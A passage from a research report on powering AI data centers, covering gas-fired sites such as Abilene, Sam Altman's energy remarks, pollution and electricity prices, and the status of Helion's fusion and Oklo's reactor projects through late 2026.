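| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | Probably the grid |

The three sites with on-site gas account for 5.4 GW of the roughly 9.6 GW planned. Only Abilene was running in April, at about 0.3 GW. Crusoe, the company building it, says the site draws mainly on the Texas grid and its renewable energy. Cleanview reports that Crusoe also installed 360 MW of gas turbines there. Texas approved the gas plant's permit in six days.

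Crusoe finished the first two buildings in a year. It planned to finish the next two in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. During the first winter, the site went down for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. Altman blamed an outage on a "crazy weather event". Epoch AI expected the full 1.2 GW by the end of 2026.

Cleanview contrasts Abilene with the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses. The Indiana campus relied on the grid and passed 1 GW in March 2026, though that figure probably includes cooling. The comparison shows that on-site gas does not guarantee speed. It is weaker evidence that waiting for the grid is faster, because most of the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, which a developer starting in 2026 cannot do.

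Abilene has also been expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost per gigawatt at $19.2 billion including the gas plants, compared with $9 to $11 billion for a typical data center building without chips. At the prices Pandey and colleagues give, a gigawatt of turbines with some spares costs little more than $2 billion, so the gas plants explain only part of the difference. Working around the clock may explain some of the rest.

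The other gas sites have had trouble too. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply the Doña Ana County site.

### What Altman said after Davos

Altman soon accepted a role for fossil fuels in powering AI. In May 2025 he told the Senate that the short-term answer "probably looks like more natural gas", with some solar, and that he hoped for advanced fission and fusion in the medium term, according to the transcript in Senator John Curtis' *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, he named natural gas as the short-term solution and predicted that fusion and solar would dominate in the long term. He answered "Electrons" when the economist Tyler Cowen asked what he most needed to get more computing power.

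At the same Senate hearing, Altman also said that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" and that energy supply would limit the supply of AI. A few weeks later, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" once the production of data centers is automated. That convergence is a long way off. If everything in a $33 billion site wore out in five years, electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would make up only about 7% of the combined yearly cost of construction and power. For Altman to be right, chips and buildings would have to become far cheaper, which he expects robots to make possible. In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, Luccioni (2025) objected to the premise, linking his remarks to an industry belief that better AI must mean bigger AI.

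In early 2026 Altman sounded more worried about construction time than about energy sources. At an infrastructure conference in Washington, he said he had "no doubt" that the world would learn to build huge amounts of generation from a mix that included gas, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. But demand was growing so fast that he was "hoping for a miracle" in how much AI models could do per watt, to allow time for construction. He named turbines, transformers and a lack of skilled workers among the obstacles, all of which limit how fast companies can build with existing technology.

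### Pollution and electricity prices

Building this way has increased AI's use of fossil fuels. According to Ostrovsky, the non-renewable share of data centers' electricity rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, against 57% for the American grid. These figures probably count nuclear power as renewable, since fossil fuels alone supply more than half of American electricity. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that gas will generate most of the additional electricity needed by 2030 and that American gas production will have to rise by 10 to 20%. Altman's claim that the new supply would not burn carbon has been wrong so far, though data centers still cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

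Gas turbines also pollute the air locally with nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers working with *Time* magazine found that nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods had spiked after the company installed the turbines.

The effect on electricity bills is harder to establish. New data centers can raise other customers' bills if those customers pay for the grid upgrades, or lower them by helping pay for existing lines. A 2025 Berkeley Lab study found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of electricity, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

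Data centers may now be raising electricity prices in PJM's region. Wholesale prices there were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. The cost of PJM's auction for future capacity had jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. Some analysts blame PJM's forecasts of data center demand rather than the electricity those sites use. They point to Texas, where data centers are also multiplying but prices depend less on forecasts and have risen only about as fast as the national average. Works in Progress blames the connection queue, estimating that the auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting five years or more.

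## What became of Helion and Oklo by late 2026

By late 2026, neither Helion nor Oklo was operating a power plant. Both had far more money than when Altman spoke at Davos, and he had stepped back from the leadership of both. Helion matters more for his claim because fusion was his leading example of a breakthrough, and Helion had promised to deliver it years sooner than its competitors.

### How Helion's machine would work

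Helion plans to turn the movement of the hot fuel directly into electric current, in pulses that each last less than a millisecond. Most fusion companies plan instead to use the heat of fusion to boil water and drive a steam turbine.

Helion's *Engineered for power generation* describes how its machine generates electricity. Capacitors, which store electricity and release it quickly, send current through magnetic coils. At each end of the machine, the coils heat a puff of gas into a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms. The current inside each plasma creates a magnetic field that closes on itself and holds the plasma in a ring. Magnets then fire the two rings at each other at a million miles an hour. The rings merge in the middle, where stronger magnets compress them, heating them past 100 million degrees Celsius, and nuclei fuse. The fusion energy makes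 the plasma expand and push back against the magnets' field, and the changing field drives a current through the coils into the capacitors. Helion compares this to an electric car that recharges its battery when it brakes.

Helion plans to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in water, with helium-3, a light form of helium that is very rare on Earth. Nearly all the energy from that reaction goes into a proton and an ordinary helium nucleus. Both carry an electric charge, so they can push on a magnetic field. Deuterium fuses more easily with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but about four-fifths of the energy then goes into neutrons, which have no charge and fly straight through the field.

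Helion intends to make its own helium-3 by fusing deuterium with deuterium. Some of those reactions produce helium-3 directly, and the rest produce tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of about 12 years. *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (2023), by the Helion physicists Kirtley and Milroy, describes a separate plant that would make fuel this way at a slight loss of energy. The power plants would have to make up that loss.

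### How much fusion a pulse needs

A simplified energy balance shows why Helion cares so much about recovering energy. Suppose the capacitors put energy E into a pulse, fusion adds energy F, and the machine recovers a fraction r of the total. The capacitors finish with more energy than they started with only if r × (E + F) is greater than E, or:

F > E × (1 − r) ÷ r

The capacitors of Polaris, Helion's current prototype, hold at least 50 megajoules, according to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*. That is about 14 kilowatt-hours, worth a little over a dollar at the American industrial price of January 2024. If a pulse uses 50 megajoules, fusion has to add the following amounts to break even.

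| Share of energy recovered | Deuterium and helium-3 | Deuterium and tritium, if neutrons take four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6 megajoules | 13 megajoules |
| 90% | 5.6 megajoules | 28 megajoules |
| 80% | 12.5 megajoules | 62.5 megajoules |

In *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, Kirtley argues that a machine that recovers nearly all the energy put into each pulse can produce net electricity without reaching even scientific break-even, the threshold that the Livermore laser passed in 2022. At 95% recovery, fusion needs to add only about 5% of the energy that went into the pulse. At 80%, it needs to add almost five times as much.

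A power plant must do better than break even. If Orion, the 50-megawatt plant that Helion is building, fired pulses of this size ten times a second, each pulse would have to produce a surplus of 5 megajoules. Fusion would have to add about 8 megajoules per pulse at 95% recovery, or 19 at 80%. The real requirements would be higher, because the plant also needs electricity for pumps, cooling and fuel processing.

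The 95% figure is therefore central to Helion's case, and the evidence for it is thin. According to *Direct Energy Conversion for Fusion*, Helion measured it on early machines with no plasma inside, by sending energy from the capacitors into the magnets and back. Nobody has published a demonstration with a fusion plasma. A plasma loses energy by giving off X-rays and leaking particles, and the coils cannot recover all of that. In Kirtley and Milroy's calculations, leakage is the main loss at most temperatures.

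### Polaris and the missing net electricity

Helion had expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity in 2024, but the machine only started operating at the end of that year. In January 2026 it began running on deuterium and tritium. The following month, Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had achieved measurable fusion with this fuel and reached 150 million degrees, both firsts for a private company. Its previous prototype had reached 100 million degrees.

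Ryan McBride, a fusion specialist at the University of Michigan, reviewed some of the data and said he saw evidence of both results. His review makes them more credible than the company's word alone. But Helion's announcement included neither the fusion energy per pulse nor the share of energy recovered, the two numbers needed to calculate the energy balance. The fuel was also wrong for testing Helion's method of making electricity, because neutrons carried away most of the energy.

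Helion has not announced net electricity. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company had changed its goal. Its Polaris machine now has to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means showing that some fusion energy reached the capacitors as electricity. This is a much easier test than producing net electricity. If fusion added 1 megajoule to a 50-megajoule pulse and the machine recovered 80% of the total, the capacitors would receive 40.8 megajoules. About 0.8 of those would have come from fusion, so Polaris would pass despite a net loss of more than 9 megajoules.

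Helion says "net electricity" was unclear and did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose. The claim that it was unclear is hard to accept, because the term has a plain meaning and Helion chose it in 2021.

### The objections of Nicolas and Lackner

According to Neuhauser, two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he also said he was pessimistic about any fusion company's chances of making electricity.

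An error that large would matter more than whether Helion recovers 80% or 95% of the energy in each pulse. At 95% recovery, Polaris needs to produce 2.6 megajoules to break even. If it produced a hundredth of that, Helion would have to recover 99.95% to break even.

Helion expects the ions (nuclei) in its plasma to stay much hotter than the electrons, but Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, found that this temperature difference probably would not last in a power plant. Electrons do not fuse, but hot ones radiate energy away and add to the pressure that the magnets must contain, which leaves less room for fuel. In Kirtley and Milroy's formula, for a given magnetic field and ion temperature, fusion power is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + t)², where t is the electron temperature divided by the ion temperature. Electrons at a tenth of the ions' temperature therefore allow 3.3 times as much fusion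 power as electrons that are as hot as the ions.

In Kirtley and Milroy's model, if the electrons stay cool, fusion of deuterium and helium-3 produces more energy than the plasma loses once the ions pass about 115 million degrees. If the electrons are as hot as the ions, the threshold is about 230 million degrees. The 150 million degrees reported for Polaris lies between the two. Falling below the higher threshold would not by itself rule out net electricity, because Helion also counts on recovering energy that the model treats as lost, but the recovery would have to be very good.

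Helion has some experimental support. Kirtley and Milroy report that its earlier machines produced ions up to ten times hotter than the electrons. They also accept that in a plasma hot enough to sustain itself, the particles released by fusion mainly heat the electrons. Helion responds to Lackner that each pulse ends, and the machine recovers the energy, before the ions have time to cool. It responds to Nicolas that its circuits recover far more energy than historical estimates suggest. The second response is weaker because the dispute is partly about whether those circuits perform as well when the machine contains a plasma.

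Helion could answer much of this by publishing its measurements. It already records the capacitors' voltage before and after each pulse, and Helion's *Measuring electricity production from fusion* says this is done to determine exactly how much electricity the machine recovers. Neuhauser writes that the company shares much less of its research than its competitors do. But Alan Hoffman, who has worked on this type of plasma for more than 40 years, reviewed the Polaris results and found them encouraging. Still, until Helion publishes an energy balance for a pulse with fusion fuel, outsiders have good reason to side with the critics.

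### Orion and the Microsoft contract

Helion began work on Orion's site in Malaga, Washington, in July 2025, before it had used Polaris to show that its method produces electricity. Kirtley says the company moves quickly by working on both at once. In February 2026 he said Helion was still on schedule to send its "first electrons" to the grid in 2028, according to *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026). At the time, Helion was building the plant but had not started assembling the fusion machine, whose design still needed work.

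In June the Washington Department of Health gave Orion a licence for radioactive materials and another for radioactive air emissions. Helion says this makes it the first company in the world with the approvals to build and operate a fusion power plant (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). The licences cover safety, staff and facilities, so they remove one possible cause of delay but are not evidence that the machine will produce power.

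Helion has also become vaguer about what Orion will do in 2028. It used to predict on its website that the plant would begin producing electricity by then. By September 2026 it promised only "initial operations", without defining them. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and Helion has acknowledged that it will not do so before 2029 or 2030.

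Helion's 2023 promise allowed up to a year after startup to reach full power, so a delay until 2029 would not break it, but a delay until 2030 probably would. According to Siebens, the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to be connected to the grid and to "begin operations" by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment. A plant can draw power from the grid to run tests without sending any back, so Helion might meet the deadline without selling any electricity.

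Even so, Helion's schedule is faster than its best-known rival's. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to start its prototype in 2027 and a 400-megawatt power plant in the early 2030s.

### Investors and the American government

Helion has continued to raise money despite these doubts. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its January 2025 valuation, Mathur reported for Reuters. That brought its total funding to $1.5 billion. A week after Neuhauser's article appeared in September, Helion added another $35 million to the round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

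In October the US Commerce Department said it planned to invest $175 million in return for a non-voting stake in Helion. At the company's June valuation, that would buy about 1%. According to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), the money would come from a programme under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026) describes the award as still only "potential". Helion would use it to develop switching chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses its machines need. Better switches could help it recover more energy, but they would not make the plasma produce more fusion.

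A high valuation is weak evidence that Helion's physics works, because an investor can reasonably pay for a small chance of owning part of the first working fusion company. Some energy investors told Neuhauser that they doubted Helion's approach.

Stenlund puts Altman's share of Helion at about a third, which would be worth roughly $5 billion at the June valuation. Neither Altman nor Helion appears to have published the exact figure.

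### The talks between Helion and OpenAI

On 23 March 2026 Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because the company and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He kept his financial interest and said he would stay out of any negotiations (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). He still has a conflict of interest, because a large order from OpenAI would make his Helion shares more valuable and OpenAI's negotiators presumably work for him.

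Axios reported the same day, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion. The deal under discussion would initially guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output. The talks centred on 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035.

Five gigawatts is the output of 100 plants the size of Orion. If that 5 GW were only 12.5% of Helion's production, the company would need 40 GW, or 800 plants, by 2030. At the same share, supplying OpenAI with 50 GW in 2035 would require 400 GW, or 8,000 plants. Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that the whole United States will use an average of about 630 GW in 2030. OpenAI's share might rise over time, which would reduce these totals, but Helion had yet to assemble its first plant, so even 100 by 2030 is not credible.

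The reported terms make more sense as an option that depends on fusion working. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, OpenAI would secure a place in the queue if it did, but many conditions had to be met first, including choosing a site. Helion said in March that it had no new customers to announce beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor, which plans a 500-megawatt fusion plant with it. Mathur's article in June named the same two customers and still described the work with OpenAI as exploratory.

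### Oklo

Oklo's technology is much less speculative than Helion's because it relies on fission. Its commercial design, Aurora, is a small fast reactor. Ordinary nuclear plants use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium and to carry away heat. A fast reactor doesn't slow the neutrons, and Aurora uses liquid sodium to carry away the heat. Engineers have run sodium-cooled reactors for decades, although few have been commercial successes. Aurora also needs more highly enriched uranium than ordinary plants use, so Oklo cannot buy standard reactor fuel for it. The company has raised Aurora's planned output from 15 megawatts to as much as 75.

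Oklo joined the New York Stock Exchange in May 2024 through the merger with Altman's shell company. Altman stepped down as chairman in April 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest if OpenAI wanted to buy Oklo's power. He left Helion's board 11 months later for much the same reason.

The listing gave Oklo access to far more capital than the merger had provided. By November 2026 it had $3.1 billion, according to Prior's *Oklo (NYSE* (2026). It lost $41.75 million in the third quarter, up from $29.72 million a year earlier (dpa-AFX, *Oklo Inc. Q3 Loss Climbs*, 2026). At that rate the money would last more than 18 years, but building reactors will cost far more than designing them.

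Oklo has made more progress with a test reactor than towards generating electricity. In August 2026 the US Department of Energy authorised it to load fuel and begin startup tests at its Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Lockhart, Texas, according to *DOE Authorisation Clears Oklo Groves Reactor for Fuel Loading and First Criticality* (Holloway, 2026). Reaching criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, would show that Oklo can build and start a reactor, which it had not done when Altman spoke at Davos. But Groves is designed to make isotopes, such as those used in medicine, and the approval came through a federal programme for pilot reactors. A commercial power plant normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had rejected Oklo's first application.

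In November 2026 Oklo obtained another clearance from the Energy Department and signed a fuel deal, Prior reported. It also signed an agreement to reserve manufacturing capacity in North Carolina (Scott, 2026). These steps address real obstacles, since a reactor developer with a sound design can still wait years for fuel or parts. They do not establish when Oklo will first sell electricity, which the company had once expected to do by 2027.

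### What they could supply before 2030

Oklo is one of many companies hoping to sell small reactors to the technology industry. Data center operators have made conditional deals with small reactor projects for about 45 GW, 1.5 times the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025. Supplying that much power would take about 600 reactors of 75 MW each. The deals show that large customers want steady, carbon-free power and will commit to it years ahead, but they are poor evidence of future supply because a buyer can usually withdraw if the developer fails to get a licence, raise the money or finish on time.

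Before 2030, Helion could supply at most Orion's 50 megawatts, and only if a fusion method that has not yet produced net electricity works almost on schedule, so it will more likely supply nothing. Oklo is more likely to supply some power, because fission is known to work, but probably no more than one or two reactors' worth. If Orion and two full-size Aurora reactors ran at full power by the end of 2029, they would produce 200 megawatts, less than a fifth of what the computers at Amazon's Indiana campus could already draw in November 2026.
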